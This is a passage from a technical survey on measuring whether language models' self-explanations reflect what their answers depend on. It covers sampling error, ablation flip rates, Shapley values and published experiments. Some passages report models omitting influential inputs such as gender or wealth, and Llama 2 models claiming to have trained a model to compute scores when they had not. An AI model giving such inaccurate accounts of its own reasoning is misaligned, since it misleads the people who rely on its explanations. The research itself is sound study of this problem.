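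Debt has a frequency of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.13 at ten samples and 0.04 at a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The formula misleadingly gives an error of zero for both income, which every reply named, and postcode, which none did. If the model named postcode in 26 per cent of replies overall, all ten sampled replies would still omit it about 5 per cent of the time. Ten replies without a mention are therefore good evidence only against frequencies above about a quarter. A hundred such replies would lower that bound to about 3 per cent.

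In a forced list, naming one field leaves fewer places for the others, so a comparison of two fields has to account for the dependence between their frequencies. In the loan example, every reply that names tenure leaves out debt. The gap between their frequencies is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.25 at ten samples. Treating the two frequencies as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 and overstate the precision.

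Taking more samples improves the estimate only for the temperature used. In the earlier example of three candidate tokens, a higher temperature made the model more likely to name postcode first. Samples at each temperature would converge on a different figure, and sampling alone can't show which figure best reflects how much the decision depends on postcode.

### What averaging can and cannot correct

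Suppose for the moment that stated importance and measured dependence are on a common scale from 0 to 1. Let $d$ be the measured dependence of a feature. Let $\mu$ be the average stated importance over all possible replies, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single reply, and $\bar s$ the average of $m$ independent replies. The error splits into two parts:

$$\bar s - d = (\bar s - \mu) + (\mu - d)$$

The first bracket varies from one set of samples to the next and averages zero. The second bracket is constant, so squaring the sum and taking the expected value removes the cross term:

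$$E\big[(\bar s - d)^2\big] = (\mu - d)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The expected squared error is the variance divided by $m$, plus the squared bias. More samples reduce only the variance term, so the average converges on $\mu$, which reflects the explanations the model tends to generate and may differ from what the answer depends on.

Suppose ablation measures a dependence of 0.5 on debt and 0.6 on postcode, while the long-run mention frequencies are 0.8 for debt and 0 for postcode. The expected squared errors are as follows.

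| Number of explanations | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.360 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.360 |
| unlimited | 0.090 | 0.360 |

Ten explanations remove most of the avoidable error for debt, and another ninety reduce it only slightly further. Sampling more than one explanation does not reduce the error for postcode, because every reply makes the same omission.

The nursing question is a real case of the same kind. None of the 100 explanations cited gender. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 still preferred the woman, choosing her in 70 per cent of replies, and again no explanation mentioned gender. The choice evidently depended on gender, and a thousand more explanations would probably not have mentioned it either. Pooling the two answers can't account for this result, because a pooled frequency of zero means a frequency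 of zero for each answer.

The assumption of a common scale is questionable. A mention frequency of 0.8 and an ablation that changes the answer 80 per cent of the time are different quantities, and scores that models assign directly are no easier to interpret. *LLM-Select* (2024) asked several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to score the importance of a variable in a diabetes dataset and then explain how they had arrived at the score. The Llama 2 models often cited Shapley values or permutation importance, a method that shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen. They claimed to have calculated the scores by training a model, but they hadn't trained one. These are old models, but their answers show that asking for "importance" doesn't determine what the score means.

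Researchers can avoid the problem of scale by correlating the two sets of scores across features. The benefit of averaging then depends on how well single explanations agree. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores from two separate explanations, and $\rho_\infty$ the correlation with measured dependence that unlimited sampling would reach. If there are many features and the random errors are independent, the correlation for an average of $m$ explanations is roughly

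$$\rho_m = \rho_\infty \sqrt{\frac{m r}{1 + (m-1) r}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and a ceiling of $\rho_\infty = 0.4$, the correlation is 0.28 for a single explanation and 0.38 for an average of ten. With $r = 0.9$, it is 0.38 for a single explanation. Averaging therefore helps most where explanations vary most, but it can't raise the correlation above the ceiling.

### Using several prompts

Repeating one prompt leaves its wording constant, so any effect of the wording ends up in the average. With $P$ equivalent prompts and $q$ explanations for each, the variance of the overall average is

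$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Pq}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the long-run averages of different prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among replies to the same prompt. Raising $q$ shrinks only the second term, so the researcher needs more prompts to shrink the first.

Suppose the model always names debt with one half of all equivalent wordings, and names it 60 per cent of the time with the other half. The average frequency is still 0.8, with a variance of 0.04 between prompts and 0.12 within them. The table shows three ways to use 100 requests.

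| Prompts | Explanations per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

A researcher with a single prompt would not notice the problem. The formula for repeated samples would give a standard error of 0.05 or 0, depending on the wording, because it leaves out variation between wordings. Sampling one explanation per prompt gives the smallest standard error, but the researcher can't tell how much of the variation comes from the wording. Sampling two explanations for each of fifty prompts makes this measurable but raises the standard error to 0.045.

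Shuffling the list of features is an easy way to vary a prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, tested shuffling on tasks with a known correct order, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value. They shuffled each list 20 times, had the model rank every version, and computed the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements across all 20 results. On the arithmetic task, the Kendall correlation with the correct order rose from 0.64 for a typical single run to 0.75 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. Across all their tasks, combining five rankings gave on average 67 per cent of the improvement from combining 20. Raising the temperature made little difference to the combined ranking.

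Shuffling the list reduces the effect of position bias. If a model tends to overlook items in the middle, shuffling changes which items it overlooks, so averaging across the shuffled prompts reduces the bias. Taking more samples from a single order wouldn't remove it. A bias tied to the feature itself doesn't change with the order. If the model never names postcode because loan officers don't usually cite it, moving postcode to the top of the list may not help.

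Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking converges on the correct one under certain kinds of random error, provided each pair of items comes out in the wrong order less than half the time. They could compare their sorting results with the correct order, but checking this condition for self-explanations requires a separate measurement of how much the model's output depends on each part of the input.

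### The comparison with voting over answers

Voting over repeated answers depends on a similar condition. In self-consistency decoding, which Xuezhi Wang and others proposed in 2022, a model reasons through the same question several times at a temperature above 0, and the most common final answer wins. This often improves accuracy. The experiments on ranked voting by Wang and colleagues used eight responses per question and six datasets, and gave these average accuracies:

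| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.3% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.8% | 51.7% | 53.9% |

The Borda count did better than the majority vote for all three models, which suggests that a ranking contains useful information beyond the top choice. For Gemma, majority voting did no better than a single answer.

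A majority vote over sampled explanations strengthens whatever tendency the single explanations have, including a wrong one. Suppose each explanation picks one of two features as the more important, and picks the right one with probability 0.6. A majority vote of eleven independent explanations is then right 75 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent. If the probability is 0.4, the vote of eleven is right only 25 per cent of the time, and the vote of 101 about 2 per cent.

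Taking the most common response across samples should work better for answers than for explanations. A maths problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones. Mistakes in the reasoning tend to scatter over the wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even if fewer than half of the samples reach it. Errors in explanations are more likely to coincide, because the model may give the reasons people usually give every time.

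### Experiments with repeated explanations

Matton and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of a combined score, comparing how often explanations mentioned a concept with the effects of changing the input. They used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 about medical cases. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question, such as a person's wealth or a patient's vital signs, and wrote versions with one concept removed or, for the stereotype questions only, replaced. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave 50 replies to every version, each with an answer and an explanation.

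GPT-4o also judged which concepts each explanation presented as influencing the answer. A concept's stated importance was the share of explanations that presented it this way, averaged over the original and altered questions. The answers' measured dependence on the concept was how far their distribution moved when the concept changed, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The faithfulness score was the correlation between stated importance and measured dependence, estimated with a statistical model that shared information across questions. The scores are listed below with 90 per cent credible intervals.

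| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Every score is positive, so mention frequencies carried some information about dependence. The intervals are too wide to rank the models with confidence.

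Sampling can't explain the errors on some individual questions. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that this was undetermined, but when the question left out the men's wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect of the three concepts, at 0.64, but its mention rate was 0.00. The men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and a mention rate of 1.00. Since none of the 50 replies mentioned wealth, its true mention rate is unlikely to be above about 6 per cent, so nearly all of this error is bias.

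Matton and colleagues did not compare their frequencies with single explanations, so their results don't show how much repeated sampling helped. They also averaged over explanations of different answers and of altered questions, so their frequencies only approximate a score for one input and one fixed answer.

Admoni and colleagues did hold the answer fixed, but they compared the five sampled explanations without combining them. For each explanation, they used methods such as LIME to estimate how much each input word influenced its text, then correlated these estimates with the same estimates for the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B with LIME on a set of commonsense questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The mean across all five was 0.18, but a combined explanation could score higher if the errors in the separate explanations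 partly cancelled. Some of the gap between best and worst may also be noise in LIME. Choosing the best explanation this way saves no computation, because it requires first scoring the inputs with a method such as LIME.

Other work uses repetition for different purposes. Tanneru and colleagues treat agreement between samples as a measure of confidence in an explanation, and Teofili and colleagues' Ellmer method uses self-explanations to guide a search for changes that alter the answer. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, combines many model-written explanations into one, but these describe patterns in data, such as which customers tend to leave a company, and "faithfulness" there means fit to those patterns. A combined explanation could meet that standard without showing what the language model's own answer depends on.

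None of these experiments averages repeated self-explanations of one fixed answer and tests by ablation whether the average beats a single explanation. A short search of preprints found no other experiment that does, though one may exist. The claim that averaging reduces random error is therefore supported by arithmetic and by results from related tasks such as sorting. The size of the gain in practice depends on the ratio of variance to bias, which no experiment described here has measured for self-explanations. The 50 replies per question that Matton and colleagues collected could provide a first estimate. Someone could group them by answer and recompute the correlation with measured dependence using one reply, five replies, and all the replies in the group.

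## Measuring dependence by removing or changing inputs

Suppose a researcher wants to test the mention frequencies from the ten explanations of the rejected loan application. The researcher changes one field at a time to a contrasting value, such as a high income in place of a low one, and submits each altered application 100 times, each time in a new session. The researcher also submits the original application another 100 times. The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ from the original rejection. These figures are made up.

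| Field changed | Mention frequency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| income | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| debt | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| tenure | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| postcode | 0 | 0.50 |
| none | – | 0.05 |

Income ranks first and tenure third in both columns, but debt and postcode swap places. The Spearman correlation is $1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. The explanations were fairly stable, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.76, so checking stability alone would not have revealed the mismatch. With only four fields, the correlation is weak evidence, because 11 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.2 or higher. The postcode row is stronger evidence, because changing the postcode reversed half of the decisions and no explanation mentioned it.

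### Measures of dependence

Let $y$ be the original answer and $M(x_{-i}^{(t)})$ the model's answer on trial $t$ after a change to feature $i$. Over $n$ trials, the flip rate is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{-i}^{(t)}) \neq y\big]$$

The baseline flip rate $F_0$ comes from the same formula with the input unchanged.

Pawar and colleagues call $F_i$ the empirical necessity score. They pair it with an empirical sufficiency score, for which they keep one feature and remove the other changeable information:

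$$PS_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{+i}^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

For the choice of a financial adviser, they wrote "unknown" in the other 17 client fields and left the list of advisers unchanged. High values of either score indicate influence, but the two scores can rank features differently. For the three features that a model named, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35 for adviser recommendation, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.87 for rating the risk of a prompt.

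Other measures grade a whole attribution. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model gives the original answer to input $x$. A user who sees only text can estimate it by repeating the query. Let $A$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = q(x) - q(x \text{ without } A)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = q(x) - q(\text{only } A)$$

Good attributions have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features makes the answer less likely, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features preserves the answer. Readers can confuse this sufficiency with the empirical sufficiency score of Pawar and colleagues, for which a high value is good. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on $k$, so researchers often average them over several values of $k$, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes.

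A deletion curve removes features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots $q$ after each step. If $q_k$ is the value after $k$ removals, the area under the curve is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of features. A low area is good. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reads the curves in this way: the faster the drop, the more faithful the scores.

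| Measure | Procedure | Sign of influence or of a good attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, or empirical necessity | change one feature | high |
| Empirical sufficiency | keep one feature, remove the others | high |
| Comprehensiveness | remove the top features | high |
| Sufficiency | keep only the top features | low |
| Area under the deletion curve | remove features from the top down | low |

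In the loan example, income and debt rank highest in the explanations, while income and postcode rank highest by flip rate. Suppose the researcher changes fields in pairs, again using contrasting values instead of blanks.

| Top two fields | Rejections after changing them | Comprehensiveness | Rejections after changing the other two | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income and debt | 35% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.55 |
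| income and postcode | 15% | 0.80 | 75% | 0.20 |

Income alone accounts for 0.55 of the explanations' comprehensiveness of 0.60. A set can score well even if one of its features adds little, so it helps to compare its score with those of other sets of the same size. Deletion curves need a similar comparison between orders. If rejections fall to 40, 35, 25 and 10 per cent as the researcher changes fields in the order of the explanations, the area under the curve is 0.38. If they fall to 40, 15, 12 and 10 per cent in the order of the flip rates, it is 0.30.

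### What to put in a feature's place

The flip rate of a field depends on its replacement. For an applicant with a low income, four common choices correspond to four situations.

| Replacement | Altered application | What the flip rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no income line | how the model decides when the form never mentions income |
| Mask | "income: unknown" | how it decides when income is visibly missing |
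| Neutral token or value | a typical income | whether the decision depends on this income being lower than usual |
| Contrasting value | a high income | whether the opposite income would have changed the decision |

A neutral replacement for a single word can be a filler token with no meaning of its own. For a record field, it can usually be a typical value of that field.

Pawar and colleagues compared replacing a feature's value with a contrasting value and replacing it with "unknown" in adviser recommendation, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the feature the model named first, the average flip rate was 0.615 with a contrasting value and 0.531 with "unknown". The rates were 0.438 and 0.335 for the feature named second, and 0.322 and 0.254 for the third. The choice of replacement changed the size of these averages but not their order, so flip rates from studies with different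 replacements are not directly comparable. Pawar and colleagues preferred contrasting values for client profiles because a missing value may itself affect the recommendation.

Their rule for contrasting values hardly changes priorities in the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, it replaces $x$ with $11 - x$, so a 1 becomes a 10 but a 5 becomes a 6. A priority near the middle can therefore have a low flip rate even if the model's output depends strongly on it.

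Replacing a risky passage with another from the same risk category tests for sensitivity to small differences. When Pawar and colleagues did this in the risk-rating task, the rating changed in about 31 per cent of trials on average, whether the model had named the category first, second or third. Contrasting passages changed the rating in 71 per cent of trials for the category named first. Some of the same-category changes may reflect real differences in severity between the two passages, but some may come from the wording alone.

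Any replacement can create an unnatural input, and the model may respond to the unnaturalness instead of the missing information. For example, replacing only the age of a retired client can produce a 25-year-old pensioner. Deleting a word can also reverse the meaning of the remaining text, as when "not bad" becomes "bad".

Madsen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by explaining in the prompt that a marker stood for redacted text. They replaced important words with this marker rather than deleting them, because deletion could leave ungrammatical sentences. The prompt also allowed the answer "unknown", since a model that may only reply "approve" or "reject" has to choose one even when the remaining text gives it no basis for either. With Llama 2 70B, the added explanation hardly affected accuracy on intact texts.

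This forced choice can distort empirical sufficiency. Suppose the loan model rejects any application with three blank fields because it is incomplete. Each of the four fields would then seem sufficient for the rejection. A query with every field blank would expose the problem, since the model would reject that application too.

Researchers also need a rule for replies that give no valid decision. Pawar and colleagues exclude them. Madsen and colleagues expect the model to be unable to classify the text if the explanation is faithful. If a model replies "I need the applicant's income to decide", excluding that reply discards a sign that the model depends on income.

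### Redundant features

Changing one loan field at a time misses redundant fields, just as occlusion missed the redundant words "terrible" and "awful". Suppose the model rejects anyone who has high debt or a short job tenure, and this applicant has both. Improving only one still leaves a reason for rejection, so the decision stays the same.

Shapley values again give each redundant feature a score of one half. Debt and tenure would get the same scores if the model instead rejected an applicant only when debt was high and tenure was short.

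| Rule for rejection | Flip rate of each field | Empirical sufficiency of each field | Shapley value of each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| either fact is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both facts are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Shapley values therefore show that both fields matter but don't distinguish the two rules. Measuring both necessity and sufficiency does distinguish them, and takes much less computation. The applicant would want to know which rule applies, since paying off the debt would help under only one of them.

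In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show another fault of single removals with a case in which both features are necessary. Removing either feature changes the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, although removing both also changes it by only 1. When either feature is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so the scores add up to 0. Shapley values add up to the full change in both cases, a property called efficiency.

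Scoring each feature separately cannot describe a match between two parts of an input. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that relies on a name occurring in both the claim and the evidence. Researchers can look for such combinations directly when the record is short. For example, a loan application with four fields and two possible values for each has 16 versions, and researchers can compute every measure in this section from the results of testing them all.

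### Random outputs in Shapley values

The standard Shapley formula assumes that the same subset of features always produces the same output. But given an application with only income and debt filled in, a language model may reject it on one query and approve it on the next. Naudot and colleagues therefore define the value of a subset as the average of $n$ sampled outputs, each converted into a number. They compare two ways of using these values.

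One method queries the model again each time a subset appears in the formula, so the efficiency property fails. When all the scores are added, the positive and negative terms for each intermediate subset should cancel, but two independent draws for the same subset usually differ, which leaves a remainder. Larger samples shrink the remainder but don't guarantee that it disappears.

In the other method, the program stores the first result for each subset and reuses it. This restores efficiency and reduces the number of distinct queries, from 64 to 16 for four fields if each value is a single draw. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing results may make the model look less random than it is. The stored results are still random, so a second run with an empty store would produce different scores. A sensible compromise is to store an average of many draws for each subset and repeat the whole calculation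 to see how much the scores vary.

For longer inputs, they propose computing Shapley values within a small window that slides along the list of features, while all features outside the window stay in place. With 18 fields and a window of three, this takes 128 queries instead of 262,144. However, the scores no longer satisfy efficiency, and two features with identical roles can receive different scores. If a feature's redundant partner is outside its window, the method also misses the dependence, just as a single removal would.

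Naudot and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, asking for a diagnosis from lists of four to ten symptoms. The stored version stayed closest to the version with fresh draws, and single removals fluctuated more. They used a separate model that represents sentences as vectors to score how similar each reply's text was to the original, so a reply that words the same diagnosis differently counts as a partial change. A fixed list of possible answers would avoid this.

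### The baseline flip rate

The unchanged loan application flips in 5 per cent of queries, so part of every flip rate may be noise. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.55 for income, 0.45 for postcode, 0.15 for tenure and 0.05 for debt. Without this step, debt would appear to have twice the effect. The difference has a simple meaning, because each flip rate is one minus the probability of the original answer:

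$$F_i - F_0 = q(x) - q(x_{-i})$$

It is the drop in the probability of the original answer, which equals the comprehensiveness of a one-feature explanation.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the order of fields within one application, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.2, but it matters when researchers combine applications. If the model rejects a particular applicant in 70 per cent of queries, the baseline is 0.30, and a field with no influence has a flip rate of 0.30. Without subtraction, that field could outrank one that really changed the decision in a clear-cut case.

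The difference can also be negative. If doubling the debt makes rejection certain, the flip rate is 0, below the baseline of 0.05, even though the model responded to the change. Flip rates are poor at detecting changes that reinforce the original answer, particularly when the model already gives that answer almost every time.

A small difference from the baseline may be due to chance. With 100 queries for each version, the difference for debt is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.04, so debt may have no effect. The researcher would need about 430 queries of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference this small, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, but only about ten of each for the difference found for income.

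Pawar and colleagues used three trials per feature and do not report a baseline. At a true flip rate of 0.5, three independent trials have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3}} \approx 0.29$$

and the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated answers usually agree, so the actual error may be smaller. In the risk-rating task, however, a change of one point on a five-point scale counted as a flip. A model that wavers between a 3 and a 4 would produce flips without any change to the input.

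Small samples cause more trouble when a study picks out the highest score. Suppose 15 features all have a true flip rate of 0.2, and each gets three independent trials. The chance that at least one scores 2/3 or more is 81 per cent. Pawar and colleagues risk this error when they compare the strongest feature left out of an explanation with the weakest one in it. Researchers can avoid it by selecting features on one set of trials and scoring them on another.

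Repeating the unchanged input measures the model's randomness but not its sensitivity to edits as such. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, measured flip rates for edits of different strengths. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each edit from 0, for a paraphrase or another change with no bearing on the reasoning, to 3, for a change that clearly supports a different answer. For a given strength $s$,

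$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{number of edits of strength } s \text{ that changed the answer}}{\text{number of edits of strength } s}$$

On 96 edited questions, the ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with a human annotator's. A standard measure of distance in meaning between the two texts had a correlation of −0.10, because a large change in meaning can be irrelevant to the question.

Le and colleagues edited questions from four multiple-choice datasets and tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Edits of strength 0 often changed more than 20 per cent of the answers. Some of these edits may have mattered more than the rating model's scores indicated, but the result suggests that answers often flip because of the rewording. They therefore subtract $FR(0)$ from $FR(3)$. The loan researcher could run a similar control by writing the same income in a different format. If that alone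 reversed 20 per cent of the decisions, the flip rates of 0.10 for debt and 0.20 for tenure would no longer be evidence that either field matters.

### Rankings that change between seeds

Methods that sample subsets of features can give different results between runs even when the model is consistent. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) applied Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, to a small BERT model, now an old type, that classified restaurant reviews. The study repeated each estimate with five random seeds, which determine the subsets sampled, and compared the resulting word rankings.

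| Subsets sampled | Spearman correlation between seeds | Top-five words in common | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 seconds |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 seconds |

Agreement was worse for longer texts. A slower estimator, which adds words in 25 random orders, reached 0.84 but took about three minutes per review.

This noise limits how strongly self-explanations can correlate with Kernel SHAP attributions. If the correlation between two runs is $r$, then even an attribution identical to the true Shapley values would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{r}$ with a single run, which is 0.40 with 200 subsets and 0.79 with 8,000. A low correlation between stated importance and a Kernel SHAP ranking may therefore be due to noise in the ranking.

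Records with fewer features can have the same problem. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one record from a dataset of dried beans, and the sets of features with non-zero scores had a Jaccard overlap of 0.74. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs on several datasets and found that the top feature differed in 32 to 43 per cent of comparisons on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, depending on how the program sampled. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the top feature stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs. When the leading features have nearly equal scores, small changes in those scores can easily reorder them. For a record with four fields, an exact calculation removes the variation caused by sampling.

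Correlated features are harder to rank, and more sampling can't fix this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and found that 23 per cent of the feature pairs had an unstable order. Rankings became less stable as the correlation between features rose. The paper compared retrained models, not repeated queries to one model, but its result is still a reason to avoid a general claim that income matters more than postcode. The two often carry overlapping information, and the next version of the loan model might rely on them in a different proportion.

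### Tests that reward longer explanations

Removing more words usually changes the answer more, so a test can favour an explanation for its length. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this fault in a family of soft tests designed to avoid the unnatural inputs that complete removal creates. In the version they describe, the test picks words at random and sets the numbers that represent them inside the network to zero. A word with score $s_i$ is kept with probability $s_i$ for soft sufficiency and $1 - s_i$ for soft comprehensiveness. High values are good on both measures, which again reverses the usual sufficiency scale.

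In the sufficiency test, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method that assigns higher scores therefore keeps more of the text, and the model's output stays closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four methods based on gradients or similar signals kept between 18 and 21. Although the random scores contained no information about the model, their soft sufficiency was better, at 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the four methods.

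Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. All methods then keep the same expected share of the text. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models tested, but on comprehensiveness they did better on average than at least two of the eight real methods for each model. Most methods beat random scores only at values of $\pi$ above about one half. The correction removes an unfair advantage, but these results leave doubt about how well the comprehensiveness test distinguishes good attributions from bad ones. Huang and Chan's attribution method came first on that test, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

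Soft tests require access to the network's internals, which rules them out for most commercial models. Ordinary removal is affected by the same bias, so a self-explanation that names six fields will tend to have higher comprehensiveness than one that names two, whatever its quality. A fair comparison keeps the number of features equal and includes random sets of the same size.

### Behaviour and internal processing

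Parcalabescu and Frank object that behavioural tests measure self-consistency rather than internal processing. This objection applies to every test that needs only a text interface. Le and colleagues accept that it applies to their own test, since a model can give an explanation that fits its behaviour but reach the answer in a different way.

How an input affects the output can matter a great deal. One loan model might have learned that borrowers in a certain postcode often default, while another might use the postcode to guess the applicant's ethnic background. Both could have a postcode flip rate of 0.50, and an explanation that named the postcode would pass the same test for both. Telling the models apart would require examining the network itself, or at least running further queries designed to separate the two hypotheses.

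Le and colleagues add that if an explanation is inconsistent with a model's behaviour, the model must have followed a different process. This inference depends on the quality of the test. Debt's flip rate is close to the baseline, which could mean that debt was wrongly named in the explanations, but redundancy or a weak replacement could also produce that result. Changing income and debt together reduces rejections only from 40 to 35 per cent, so income was probably not hiding a large effect of debt, though tenure or postcode could still be hiding one.

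The evidence on postcode doesn't have this weakness. Apart from chance, the two sets of queries differed only in the postcode, so changing it caused the extra 45 percentage points of flips, whatever happened inside the network. The explanations left out something the decision depended on. This was shown only for one application, one pair of postcodes, and the researcher's prompt and temperature, and a less contrasting postcode might have reversed fewer decisions.

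## How well stated importance matches measured dependence

In the invented loan example, the explanations agreed with the flip rates about income but missed the postcode. Similarly, in experiments on real models, stated importance usually matches measured dependence better than chance, but self-explanations often leave out an input that changes the answer. Most of these experiments collected one explanation per input, so their figures are for single explanations, not for scores that combine several.

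### Early comparisons

Huang and colleagues compared the importance scores ChatGPT gave to words in 100 film reviews with scores from occlusion and LIME. ChatGPT returned only text, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and measured how much that number changed when they removed words.

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness, explanation first | Sufficiency, explanation first | Comprehensiveness, answer first | Sufficiency, answer first |
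|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better, but the three methods differed greatly in which words they scored as important. LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions of each review, which took about 20 minutes.

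When conflicting attributions get similar scores, the test may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for this. ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed when words were removed. When the explanation came first, removing a single word made no difference for 82.6 per cent of words. For a review that called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure movies ever, ChatGPT's confidence fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. The comparison also had no random ranking, so it can't show that any of the three methods beat chance.

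Huang and colleagues also showed ChatGPT sample explanations with finer scores, and ChatGPT tended to copy the scores. If "the" scored 0.163 in the sample, it was likely to score 0.163 in the new review too, which suggests that ChatGPT was imitating the sample more than reporting on its new decision.

Madsen and colleagues used a redaction test that doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. A list of important words passes if the model can't classify the text without them. They tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks, using only inputs that the model had classified correctly. No type of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. For film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. The word lists of Llama 2 70B did well only on judging whether one text follows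 from another and on simple story puzzles, in which only two words matter to a human reader.

This test is demanding for long texts. A film review may contain a dozen words that reveal its verdict, and a list fails if the words it omits are enough to reveal that verdict. A list can therefore fail because it is incomplete, even if every word on it mattered.

Llama 2 70B passed about as often when Madsen and colleagues asked what "you" would consider important as when they asked what "a human" would. They had suggested that "you" might make a difference if the model could represent its own behaviour.

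*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such uneven results arose because some models were so poor at a task that they gave almost the same answer to every input. On one entailment task, masking every word of the input flipped none of Mistral 7B's answers, so no explanation could have passed the test. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each task and tested them again, with the same limit on masked words for every method. The table gives the share of answers that flipped on the entailment task after tuning. For a task with medical biographies, which the models already did well, it gives the share before tuning.

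| Task and model | Words the model listed | Best gradient or attention method | Random words | Words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, Mistral | 16% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Entailment, Llama 2 | 33% | 47% | 27% | 50% |
| Entailment, Llama 3 | 22% | 46% | 28% | 51% |
| Biographies, Mistral | 19% | 30% | 6% | 44% |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 21% | 37% | 16% | 50% |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 37% | 29% | 5% | 41% |

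After tuning, the best gradient method beat the model's own lists for every model and task. On entailment, the lists from two of the three models did worse than random words. The lists may have done poorly partly because models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so less of the input was masked. Tuning a model to produce labels may also have damaged its explanations. On the biographies, the untuned models' lists all beat random words, and Llama 3's lists beat the gradient methods, though with about 110 texts this lead could be due to chance. The advantage of gradients is clearest for small models tuned to a single task.

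Fayyaz and colleagues found that self-explanations were closer than gradients to human choices in only four of nine combinations of model and task before tuning, and in two of nine afterwards. One might expect higher counts, because models learn from human writing. The words that people had marked were also at least as effective as those from any other method in the table. A plausible list can therefore also be faithful, if the model relies on the same words that people would.

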